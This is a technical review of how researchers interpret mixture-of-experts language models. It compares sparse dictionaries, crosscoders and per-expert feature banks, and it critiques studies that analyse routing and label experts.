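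A good probe shows that some neuron tracks a concept the researcher picked in advance, but not that a neuron picked at random tracks anything nameable. An inventory of 30.5 million neurons is useful only if most of them track something nameable. The alternative is to train a dictionary on the residual stream, on an MoE layer's summed output, or on each expert's output separately.

### Ignoring the experts

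A dictionary trained on the residual stream needs no information about experts or routing, because the residual stream is the same kind of vector as in a dense model. Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 are of this type. According to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the dictionary for mathematics has 7,168 inputs and four features per input, which makes 28,672 features, of which 128 are active per token. A single MoE layer of R1 has 526,336 neurons. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) lists residual-stream dictionaries with about 131,000 features for gpt-oss-20b, which has about a thirtieth of R1's parameters. These sizes suggest that there is no settled rule for how many features an MoE model needs.

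Researchers usually scale the dictionary with the width of the vector, but that rule looks doubtful for MoE models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many weights as the dense Qwen3-1.7B, yet both have vectors of 2,048 entries. Both also have *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries of about 32,000 features. The Qwen Team added dictionaries with four times as many features only for Qwen3-30B-A3B and a newer MoE model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

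That seems a sensible precaution, but we can't tell from the release whether MoE models need the extra width, because none of the dense models has a dictionary with 64 features per entry. The wide MoE dictionaries also use 100 features per token where the narrow ones use 50, so any improvement could come from either change. A cleaner test would be to train a 128,000-feature dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B too, keep the number of active features fixed, and compare how much each model benefits from the added width.

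One direct comparison of dense and MoE features points the other way. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer models with equal active parameters on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer of both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that computes one list of feature strengths but has a separate decoder for each model. Each feature therefore has two directions, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

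$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert W^{dense}\rVert - \lVert W^{MoE}\rVert}{\max(\lVert W^{dense}\rVert, \lVert W^{MoE}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0 means that only the MoE model uses the feature, 0.5 means that both use it equally, and 1 means that only the dense model does. In the paper, features below 0.3 count as MoE-only and features above 0.7 count as dense-only. The crosscoder found 910 MoE-only features, 3,226 dense-only features, and 18,940 in between.

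So the MoE model had fewer features of its own, although it had more weights. There is some reason to be careful with these counts, given how the groups are defined. A feature with $\Delta = 0.7$ counts as dense-only, even though its direction in the MoE model is still 60% as long as in the dense one. The "shared" group is also mixed. Chaudhari and colleagues forced some of its features to have the same direction in both models, but many of the others have different directions, and a few have exactly opposite ones.

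 The paper includes no check of what the features mean.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that MoE models develop more specialised features, but their measurements fit that conclusion poorly. The MoE-only features were active on more tokens than the shared ones, and a specialised feature would normally be active on fewer. Earlier comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version worked with a sparsity penalty on the shared features of 0.1–0.2 times the penalty on the others, but this comparison needed a ratio of about 0.7. The study covered only one layer of two very small models, which is too little evidence to decide how wide a dictionary for DeepSeek-V3 should be.

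### Splitting a feature among the experts

A residual-stream dictionary mixes what the current layer adds with what earlier layers added. Researchers can isolate the current layer's contribution by training the dictionary on the sum of the experts' outputs instead. The exact split from the previous section then gives a feature's strength as its bias plus, for each expert, the routing weight times the dot product of the expert's output with the feature's encoder row $w$.

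Some of these terms can be negative. In the toy layer from the first section, expert 4 has routing weight 0.73 and output $(2, 0)$, and expert 2 has routing weight 0.27 and output $(0, 4)$. For a feature with $w = (1, -0.5)$ and a bias of 0.1, expert 4 contributes $0.73 \times 2 = 1.46$ and expert 2 contributes $0.27 \times (-2) = -0.54$. With the bias, the feature's strength is 1.02.

Negative contributions like expert 2's are hard to average because the recorded ones are a biased sample. If an expert pushes a feature down far enough, the feature is inactive and never enters the statistics. Zhuo and colleagues therefore set negative contributions to zero. In the example, expert 4 would get 100% of the credit, and expert 2's negative contribution would not be recorded.

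They turn these contributions into a share for each pair of expert and feature:

1. On each token where the feature is active, divide each expert's positive contribution by the sum of all the positive contributions.
2. Average the result over all the tokens where the feature is active, counting zero whenever the router didn't select the expert.
3. If the average is at least 0.2, say that the expert dominates the feature.

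"Dominates" is a strong word for this threshold, which up to five experts can meet for the same feature. Suppose a feature is active on ten tokens. Expert A supplies half of the positive contributions on four of them, and the router doesn't select it on the other six. Its share is $4 \times 0.5 / 10 = 0.2$, so it counts as dominating the feature even though it contributes nothing on six of the ten tokens.

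### What the split showed in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Zhuo and colleagues computed these shares over 1.5 billion tokens for their three dictionaries on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model without shared experts. Each dictionary has a million features and uses 100 of them per token.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with one dominating expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Features with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
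| Features with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Features dominated by an average expert | 10,786 | 9,170 | 11,439 |
| Fewest features dominated by any expert | 362 | 224 | 83 |
| Variance the dictionary fails to reproduce | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

Uneven routing weights could explain part of this concentration. If eight experts always ran together and contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.125, below the 0.2 threshold. But at layer 30 the highest routing weight on a token averages 0.231, so an expert that always had the highest weight on a feature's tokens could pass the threshold through its routing weight alone.

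Zhuo and colleagues sort the eight experts' contributions on each token and compare them with the sorted routing weights. At layer 30, the largest contribution averages 0.512 of the total, more than twice the largest routing weight. The smallest contribution averages 0.005, while the smallest routing weight averages 0.074. Negative contributions are set to zero, but this affects only about one to two of the eight experts, so it isn't the main cause of the difference.

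Sorting exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because noise alone will make some of the eight numbers larger than others. The shares over the whole corpus are better evidence, since random differences between tokens tend to average out. An average feature is active on about 143,000 of the 1.5 billion tokens (calculated), which is plenty for this averaging. A feature that activates on only a few tokens could still pass the threshold by chance.

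If most features belong to one or two experts, a researcher can describe an expert by the features it dominates. For layer 30, the team sampled up to 2,000 such features per expert and had the language model GPT-5.5 explain each one. For each feature, they gave GPT-5.5 the five passages where it was most active, five random passages where it was active, and the output words it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5.5 then named each expert from the most frequent words in the explanations.

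Some of the resulting labels are narrow. Expert 50's label was "Java and Android programming", and 86.7% of its sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of a random sample from the other experts. For expert 1, a geometry expert, the figures were 78.1% and 2.0%. Other labels cover more than one subject, such as expert 72's "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". This agrees with *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), which found that an expert's most predictive features usually fall into many unrelated groups.

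The features also show what a list of the expert's tokens would miss. One feature of expert 72 activates only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. A token count would record only the sign. GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 labels into groups, placing 28 experts under computing, 20 under mathematics and reasoning, and 21 under the form of text, such as punctuation and document layout.

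The labels are good hypotheses for now. GPT-5.5 both wrote the explanations and judged whether they fit the theme. The team labelled only layer 30, the worst reconstructed of the three layers, where the features miss a quarter of the variance in the layer's output. Each feature's strength can be divided exactly among the experts, but this division leaves out the missing quarter, so an expert that contributes mainly to that quarter could look less important than it is. Zhuo and colleagues also acknowledge that a dictionary can spread one concept over several features, so an expert that dominates 9,000 features may well have far fewer than 9,000 distinct functions.

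### A dictionary larger than the active model

The encoder and decoder of one of these dictionaries together have

$$2 \times 2048 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters in total and activates 3.3 billion per token. One layer's dictionary is thus larger than the part of the whole model that processes a token. Dictionaries of this size for all 48 layers would have 206 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the model.

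Training a dictionary takes more memory than storing it. AdamW, the optimiser Zhuo and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits per number, the weights, gradients and averages take 16 bytes per weight, or 69 GB for one dictionary, which nearly fills an 80 GB GPU. A dictionary with a million features for one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would have 15 billion parameters and need 240 GB. These figures are calculated. Sparse routing doesn't reduce the memory needed for training.

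DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert in every MoE layer, which Qwen3-30B-A3B lacks. The algebra still works with one more term in the sum, but the results might be quite different. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a preliminary measurement on Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, in which every layer has a shared expert and 128 routed ones. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component influenced a given output. In most layers, the routed experts together had at most about half of the influence, and the shared expert had the rest. The paper acknowledges that this may be an artifact of how it builds the graphs. If the pattern is real and holds for DeepSeek-V3, the shared expert could dominate many features there, and tracing each feature to its main expert would reveal little about specialisation.

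Researchers who already have a residual-stream dictionary can use the same algebra without training another one. The residual stream after layer 37 of DeepSeek R1 is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every attention block and feed-forward network up to that point. A feature in Goodfire's dictionary therefore splits exactly into contributions from these parts, including each selected expert in each earlier MoE layer. The split covers only direct contributions, so it leaves out any effect that an expert in layer 10 has by causing a later expert to write the feature.

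### One small dictionary per expert

An MoE layer already sorts its tokens among experts, but a dictionary for the experts' summed output has to relearn whatever parts of that sorting it needs. Bistras and Johnson reused the sorting by giving each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B a separate bank of 512 features. The shared expert has no bank. When the router selects an expert, that expert's bank describes its output with at most four features. Each token selects eight experts, so it has 4,096 candidate features out of 65,536 and uses up to 32 of them.

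Such a dictionary might do well for reasons unrelated to the experts' identity, such as having more features or fewer candidates to choose from. To check for this, Bistras and Johnson trained three alternatives with the same limit of 32 active features. Two choose the bank by the expert's rank among the token's eight selected experts, so the top-ranked expert always uses bank 1, whichever expert it is. The third keeps the 128 banks but shuffles the assignment of experts to banks for each new text.

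They also trained a transcoder version of each, which predicts the expert's output from the layer's input. The scores below are the share of variance explained in the experts' separate, weighted outputs, averaged over three training runs.

| Bank chosen by | Banks × features | Candidates per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide banks | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
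| Rank, small banks | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide alternative has the same number of parameters as the per-expert dictionary and sixteen times as many candidates, but it explains less. The small alternative matches the number of candidates but stores far fewer features. The shuffled alternative differs from the per-expert dictionary only in lacking a stable link between experts and banks. Its transcoder does especially badly because all eight selected experts receive the same input, so the input doesn't determine which expert's output a bank should predict.

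Some of the advantage is geometric. An expert's last matrix maps its 704 hidden neurons to 2,816 outputs, so its output can vary in at most 704 directions, a quarter of the full width. A bank that serves one expert only has to cover those directions, while a rank bank has to cover the directions of every expert that might hold that rank. Bistras and Johnson point this out but say they haven't measured how much of the gain it explains. In DeepSeek-V3, an expert's output can vary in at most 2,048 of 7,168 directions, or 29%, so a similar advantage should exist.

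The per-expert dictionary scores a sixteenth as many candidates as the wide alternative, but the SAE took 10–12% longer to train and the transcoder took 10–16% longer. The team suspects the slowdown comes from the overhead of sending vectors to the right banks and doing many small multiplications, though it didn't complete the profiling that could confirm this. MoE models pose the same difficulty for GPUs, and their developers have spent years developing fast expert kernels. A per-expert dictionary might become faster with comparable effort.

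Bistras and Johnson say this result is preliminary. It covers one layer of one model, one collection of web text and ten million training tokens, and the wide alternative might catch up if it were trained longer or with settings chosen for it. The per-expert runs came from an earlier experiment whose results the team already knew, and the team had consulted the evaluation text during development. Nobody has checked whether people can make sense of the features, or whether the model still works when the dictionary replaces the experts' outputs.

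For a researcher choosing a method, the most important missing comparison is with an ordinary dictionary on the summed output, the design that Zhuo and colleagues used. Without it, the experiment doesn't show whether separate banks work better. Comparing explained variances doesn't answer the question either, because the ByteDance dictionaries explained 75–92% of the variance of the summed output in a different model, with three times as many active features and 320 times as much text.

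The other missing comparison is with the expert's own neurons. An expert's output is a sum of one term per neuron, so a researcher could keep the four largest terms without training anything. Bistras and Johnson describe this baseline but haven't run it. If it came close to 0.518, the findings of Herbst and colleagues would suggest studying the neurons directly. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative to transcoders. They replaced dense layers with tens of thousands of small linear sublayers, of which each token uses a few, and these imitated the original layers more accurately than transcoders did. They tested this only on dense models of up to 3 billion parameters.

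### Scaling the banks to DeepSeek-V3

With 512 features for each of its 14,848 routed experts, DeepSeek-V3 would have 7.6 million features. Each expert's bank would have $2 \times 7168 \times 512 \approx 7.3$ million parameters, a sixth as many as the expert itself. All the banks together would have 109 billion parameters and take up 218 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

Sparse routing does help the researcher here, because each token uses only eight banks per layer, or 464 in the whole model. Together, those 464 banks have 3.4 billion parameters. The next table applies the proportions of four published dictionaries to every suitable layer of DeepSeek-V3. All the figures are calculated, as nobody has trained a comparable set of dictionaries on the full model.

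| Design | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 4 features per entry, as in Goodfire's R1 dictionary | 1.7 million | 25 billion |
| Residual stream, 64 per entry, as in the wide *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries | 28 million | 401 billion |
| Summed output, 512 per entry, as in the work of Zhuo and colleagues | 213 million | 3.1 trillion |
| Separate banks of 512 per routed expert, as in the work of Bistras and Johnson | 7.6 million | 109 billion |

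The banks look economical in this table partly because they are small. Dictionaries normally have several times more features than the vector has dimensions, but a bank here has only 512, a quarter of the number of neurons in a DeepSeek-V3 expert. Matching the Gemma experiment's ratio of features to neurons would require about 1,490 features per bank, or 22 million features and 317 billion parameters in total. With 16 features per neuron, the total would reach 7 trillion parameters.

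Separate banks may also learn the same feature many times. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 38% of the features on the summed output had no dominating expert or more than one. A per-expert dictionary would probably have to represent many of these features in several banks, and researchers would have to label each copy or work out which copies belong together. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how often their banks duplicate features.

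### Enough text for each expert

A per-expert dictionary learns only from the tokens routed to its expert. In DeepSeek-V3, that is one token in 32 if the load is spread evenly across experts. The other tokens train the other experts' dictionaries, and the same text can be used to train dictionaries for all 58 MoE layers.

It is more useful to count how often each feature is active. In the ByteDance dictionaries, 100 of 1,048,576 features are active per token, so an average feature was active about 305,000 times during training. In the Gemma experiment, an average feature was active at most 4,900 times. A feature in a DeepSeek-V3 bank would be active on at most one token in 4,096, because its expert runs on one token in 32 and the bank then uses four of its 512 features. Matching the ByteDance figure would take 1.25 billion tokens, less than half of what Goodfire recorded for a single layer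 of Kimi K2 Thinking. (These are all calculated.)

Rarely used experts are a much bigger problem. If an expert gets a hundredth of the average load, its bank needs 125 billion tokens to reach the same figure. At the speed estimated earlier from Goodfire's run, that would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $46,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Keeping a fixed quota of tokens for each expert saves disk space but not this computation, because the model still has to process the text to find the tokens routed to each expert. The load imbalance in DeepSeek-V3 depends on the text as well as the model, and no one seems to have published a count for the kind of mixed corpus researchers use to train dictionaries.

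A dictionary trained on the experts' summed output still has too few tokens from rarely used experts. Training reduces the average error over all tokens, so an expert that runs on very few of them has little effect on which features the dictionary learns. This may be why one expert at layer 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B dominated only 83 features when the average was 11,439, although that expert could also have a narrow function.

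Choosing text that activates a rare expert takes less compute than simply processing more text. A researcher can run a few million varied tokens, use the routing record to see which documents activate the expert, and then collect more documents like those. If an expert runs mainly on Thai legal text, a small amount of that text may provide more examples than a billion tokens of ordinary web pages. The resulting features will reflect that selection, so the researcher should also check them on the expert's tokens from the original mix. If an expert has only a few thousand tokens even after this search, the researcher would probably do better to skip the dictionary and read the examples that most strongly activate each of its 2,048 neurons.

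## Explaining routing decisions and labelling experts

The cheapest way to study an expert is to count the tokens the router sends to it, which takes only the routing record and some text sorted by subject. For an expert $E$ and a subject $u$, the useful number is

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)},$$

the subject's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of the whole corpus. If legal text makes up 2% of the corpus and 6% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the expert gets legal text no more often than the corpus alone would predict.

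Running ten million tokens through DeepSeek-V3 would take less than two GPU-hours at the speed estimated from Goodfire's run. The counts for its 14,848 routed experts and 16 subjects would fit in about 1 MB. Both figures are calculated.

### Counting by source and by word

Jiang and colleagues looked for topic specialisation in Mixtral's experts in 2024 and found almost none. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token. They ran about ten million tokens through the model from 16 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Some experts had clear spikes on one part, such as code from GitHub, but most ratios were near or below 1 in all three layers they plotted.

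The Pile is divided by source, which is a crude proxy for subject matter. A GitHub file may contain code, English comments and a licence. An expert that specialised in legal boilerplate would be only weakly associated with several sources. The ratios are evidence against experts that each specialise in a whole source, but they can't rule out narrower specialisation.

Lasy and colleagues studied routing by individual token rather than by source. They listed the experts that each token usually goes to and used the list to predict routing on new text. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that were real) and recall (the share of real selections that were predicted). The list scored 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open MoE model with 7 billion parameters, but only 0.30 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Adding the previous token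 raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.36. So token identity explains a good part of the routing in the small model and much less in the larger one.

### Word senses in DeepSeek-R1

A word with two meanings allows a cleaner test, because the token stays the same while the meaning changes. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, ran this test on the full DeepSeek R1 and on two Mixtral models. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from a public dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They prompted the model to define the word in context and started its reasoning with a fixed sentence ending in that word.

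They then counted how many experts the two runs shared at each layer and corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Two random sets of eight experts out of 256 share $8 \times 8 / 256 = 0.25$ on average. If R1 used five of the same experts for both sentences, the score would be $(5 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25) = 0.61$. For Mixtral the chance overlap is 0.5 experts, so one shared expert out of two scores 0.33. (These examples are calculated.)

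In all three models, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses. The t-statistic, which divides the difference between the two groups by its standard error, was 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for Mixtral 8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral 8x7B. The difference was largest in the middle layers of each model. Pairs with different senses still scored far above chance, at roughly 0.4 or higher on average, so the word and the fixed prompt account for much of the routing and the sense changes only part of it.

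The claim in the title, that this specialisation appears with scale, is less well supported than the finding itself. A t-statistic measures how reliably a difference can be detected, and R1 selects eight experts in each of 58 layers, while Mixtral 8x7B selects two in each of 32. More selections mean less noise, which would raise R1's t-statistic even if meaning influenced its routing no more than it influenced Mixtral's. R1 also scores barely higher than Mixtral 8x22B, which has only eight experts per layer. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that R1's larger number of experts or its training could explain the result.

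Another possible explanation is that sentences using a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar things. "Bank" next to a river and "bank" next to a loan differ in their whole context, and the target word's vector carries that context by the middle layers. The team's revised version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), helps address this with an experiment that keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with a similar or dissimilar one. It again reports statistically significant evidence of routing by meaning in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

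In the first version, Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialise in kinds of reasoning. They let R1 work through 100 steps of a simulated physics task and trained an SAE with 28,672 features on its layer 7 activations. One feature was strongest on words such as "bet", "Wait" and "probably", which suggested doubt about the current plan. Experts 133 and 136 were each among the five most frequent experts for eight of the ten tokens listed for that feature.

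Three of the five recurring experts (81, 89 and 138) also often process "reactor", "microscope" and similar words from the task, so they may simply run often on this kind of text. To show specialisation, the team would have to compare the counts with how often the same experts run on random tokens from the same reasoning. The dictionary is also questionable because the team had only 200,000 activations and trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 each, using every activation about 600 times (calculated).

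The word-sense test needs hardly any compute. If each prompt is 50 tokens long, two thousand prompts would take about seven seconds of prefill at the speed of one of Goodfire's servers (calculated). Nearly all the cost is in getting a working copy of the model.

### An expert can run without doing much

Selection counts give every selection equal weight, so they can differ sharply from a measure of contribution. Suppose an expert runs on 1,000 tokens of legal text and 1,000 tokens of code, and its weighted output has an average length of 0.1 on the legal text and 5 on the code. Code accounts for half of the expert's selections but 98% of its contribution, measured by total output length.

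An expert's input can also be a poor guide to its output. Herbst and colleagues measured both in OLMoE-1B-7B. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They used the tokens routed to the expert as its input and the tokens it promotes as its output. They found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output vector by the model's output matrix.

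| Expert | Automatic label, shortened | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX expressions | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Role-playing-game rules | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Non-Western names and places | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

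Expert 59 in layer 14 seems to help the model continue game text where a specialised term is likely to follow. Its outputs promote "raid", "spell" and "DR" (damage reduction). It mostly receives words like "and", "of" and "into", so a count of its input tokens would make it look like an expert in conjunctions and prepositions.

Herbst and colleagues use these scores to argue that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains, citing output scores that are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because merging clusters can never increase the divergence. For example, an expert that promotes words about bees more than average, and words about other insects correspondingly less, scores zero if one cluster contains all insects. Herbst and colleagues subtract the score a random expert would get, which removes sampling noise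 but not this effect. The individual cases are better evidence for their claim than the overall trend.

### One short label per expert

These examples come from a larger project to explain whole experts instead of neurons or trained features. If most neurons in an expert track one concept, and the router sends the expert only related tokens, then the expert's combined output should be coherent enough to describe in a sentence. Researchers would then not need to train a dictionary for every layer.

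For the claim about neurons, Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, from parts of speech to Python decorators. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, trained probes on the values of 1 to 64 neurons in every dense layer and every expert, and compared the best result in each model. Probes on a single neuron did much better in the MoE models. OLMoE-1B-7B even beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token.

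However, the comparison gives the MoE models many more chances to produce a high-scoring probe. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose the best probe from, whereas the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. If the load is even, only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept reach a given Qwen3 expert, which leaves about 78 for testing (calculated). The best of thousands of scores on small test sets will be higher than the best of 36 scores on large ones, even if the neurons are no cleaner. A fairer control would divide each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as the MoE layer has experts, and test each group on an equally small sample of tokens. This selection effect could explain some of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, since the gap appears in all four categories of concept.

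Labelling an expert works as follows:

1. Run about two million tokens of varied text through the model, in passages of 32 tokens.
2. For each expert, score a passage by its largest contribution on any token, using the routing weight times the length of the expert's output.
3. Keep the 40 highest-scoring passages. Give 20 of them to a language model, along with the tokens the expert promotes, and ask for a description of 3 to 12 words.
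4. Give a separate language-model call the description, ten of the remaining passages and ten passages from other experts in the same layer. Check whether it can tell them apart.

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 experts in total (calculated). They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write and score the labels. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing, often exceeded 0.9.

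The low scores tend to come from labels that are too narrow. One OLMoE expert's label, "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs following modal verbs, adverbs, and infinitives", scored 0.18. The expert promotes verbs in general, but the model that wrote the label relied too heavily on a few vivid examples such as "defeat" and "prevail". Another expert was labelled as responding to explanations after "this" or "that", because 12 of the 20 passages happened to contain such a pronoun. With both labels, the scorer accepted only valid passages but rejected nine out of ten of them.

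A label can also score high and still be wrong about what an expert detects. The label about non-Western names in the table scored 0.88, and it distinguishes the expert's strongest passages from others well enough. But when Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they concluded that the expert detects spelling patterns common in those names, such as "iy" and "az". The expert also runs on the company name GuruFocus.

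The largest limitation is that each label is based on so few passages. In two million tokens, an average Qwen3-30B-A3B expert processes about 125,000 (calculated). Both the label and its test come from the 40 passages containing the expert's most extreme moments, so the label may be accurate for those passages but describe little of what the expert does on the other 99.9% of its tokens.

### Testing labels with new sentences

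Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. They had Gemini write 20 test cases from each label and checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They then ranked the experts in the layer by how much each one's output at the trigger raised the target's score.

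In most cases, the labelled expert was the top contributor or among the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

The control figure is weak evidence for the labels because OLMoE selects only 8 of 64 experts per token. A random expert goes unselected 87.5% of the time, so going unselected in 80% of control sentences is close to what chance would predict. Being among the top eight contributors also means little more than being selected, since only eight experts contribute anything. The strong support for these 30 labels is that each expert was consistently selected on its own sentences and was often the largest single contributor. However, the method estimates the expert's direct effect from a normal run and doesn't remove the expert to see what changes.

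### Several unrelated reasons to select an expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that the router tends to group unrelated subjects together, whereas the expert-level approach assumes that it sends each expert related tokens. Text covers far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. They give the example of an expert in gpt-oss-20b that runs on words for injuries, on code and scientific notation, on the endings of brand names, and on electronic components such as diodes.

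They give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute, because when a small training batch contains only a few subjects, the router can keep all experts busy only by splitting each subject among many of them. This second reason should be weaker for models trained with large batches, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly balances its load with biases that DeepSeek-AI adjusted once per training step.

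To test the idea, they need to know which features make the router choose an expert. They start from the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. In the toy layer from the first section, expert 2 scores 2 on the input $(1, 2)$. The layer selects two experts, so expert 2 has to beat the second-highest score among the others, which is expert 1's score of 1. Expert 2's margin is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$.

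Suppose an SAE splits the input into a feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 1 and a feature with direction $(0, 1)$ and strength 2. The margin's gradient is expert 2's router column minus expert 1's, $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. Each feature contributes its strength times the dot product of its direction with the gradient, which is −1 for the first feature and +2 for the second. These contributions add up to the margin, 1. Without the second feature, the margin would fall to −1 and expert 1 would take expert 2's place. In a real model the sum is only approximate, partly because the SAE reads the residual stream before the attention block. For DeepSeek-V3, the margin would also have to account for the load-balancing bias and the limit of four nodes per token.

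For each expert, Lasy and colleagues averaged each feature's positive contributions on tokens where the router selected that expert and subtracted the average on other tokens. They took the 20 features with the largest difference, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by similarity. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B, whereas the features of an expert with a single subject should fall into one.

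Twenty features assigned at random would occupy about 16.6 of the 50 clusters, so the experts are roughly two thirds of the way from a single subject to random assignment (calculated). Expecting exactly one cluster seems too strict, though, because a broad subject like medicine might well span several. The result suggests that experts don't each have one narrow task, but an expert could still have a loose theme with many exceptions.

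### How much a dictionary improves the labels

Lasy and colleagues built a labelling method, RouterInterp, on this finding. It gives a language model examples for an expert's 45 most important features. For each feature, the examples include passages where the router selected the expert and passages where the feature was active but the router did not select it. The language model combines these examples into one description of the expert, which may list several unrelated uses.

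They compared it with simpler methods by having a second language model predict from the description whether a highlighted token went to the expert. The scores below are averages over the tested layers.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The method of Herbst and colleagues, rerun | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description written from passages, without a dictionary | 0.42 | – |
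| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, more of the improvement over token lists comes from using a language model to read passages than from the dictionary, which raises the score by another 0.07 or 0.08. Even the better-scoring version of RouterInterp is right only 47% of the time when it predicts that an expert will run.

The method of Herbst and colleagues scores much lower here than in their own tests, where it mostly scored above 0.8. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative examples per expert, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85, which is closer to the share of tokens an expert really receives. If a fraction $p$ of the examples is positive, a scorer that always answers "yes" has precision $p$ and recall 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The next table shows calculated values for this scorer and for a hypothetical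 label that accepts 80% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones.

| Share of positive examples | Always "yes" | The same invented label |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 15%, as in Lasy and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 3.1%, the average for a DeepSeek-V3 expert | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The same label looks excellent in the first row and poor in the last, so anyone who labels DeepSeek-V3's experts should report the share of positive examples along with the score, and ideally report precision and recall separately.

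Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer, a language model that rejects matches based only on a word or a broad subject. They checked it against two people on 150 examples. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86% of the time, so the scorer seems about as reliable as a human reader on this small sample.

### Domains that cross expert boundaries

An expert with several uses might still contain separate neurons for each of them. Zhou and colleagues looked for such neurons in six MoE models of up to 35 billion parameters. They used 128 documents from each of nine groups, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each neuron $i$, they computed an importance score over the tokens $t$ of a group:

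$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,h_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value, $g$ is its expert's routing weight, and $w_i$ is the column of the expert's last matrix that the neuron multiplies. The score is higher for neurons that often add a long vector to the residual stream.

They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group. Two separate halves of the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, and different groups shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Popular experts alone could produce some of that overlap, so the team also calculated the overlap expected from picking the same number of neurons from each expert at random. The real overlap within groups was 22–40 percentage points higher. Texts in the same group therefore share particular neurons inside the experts, as well as the experts themselves.

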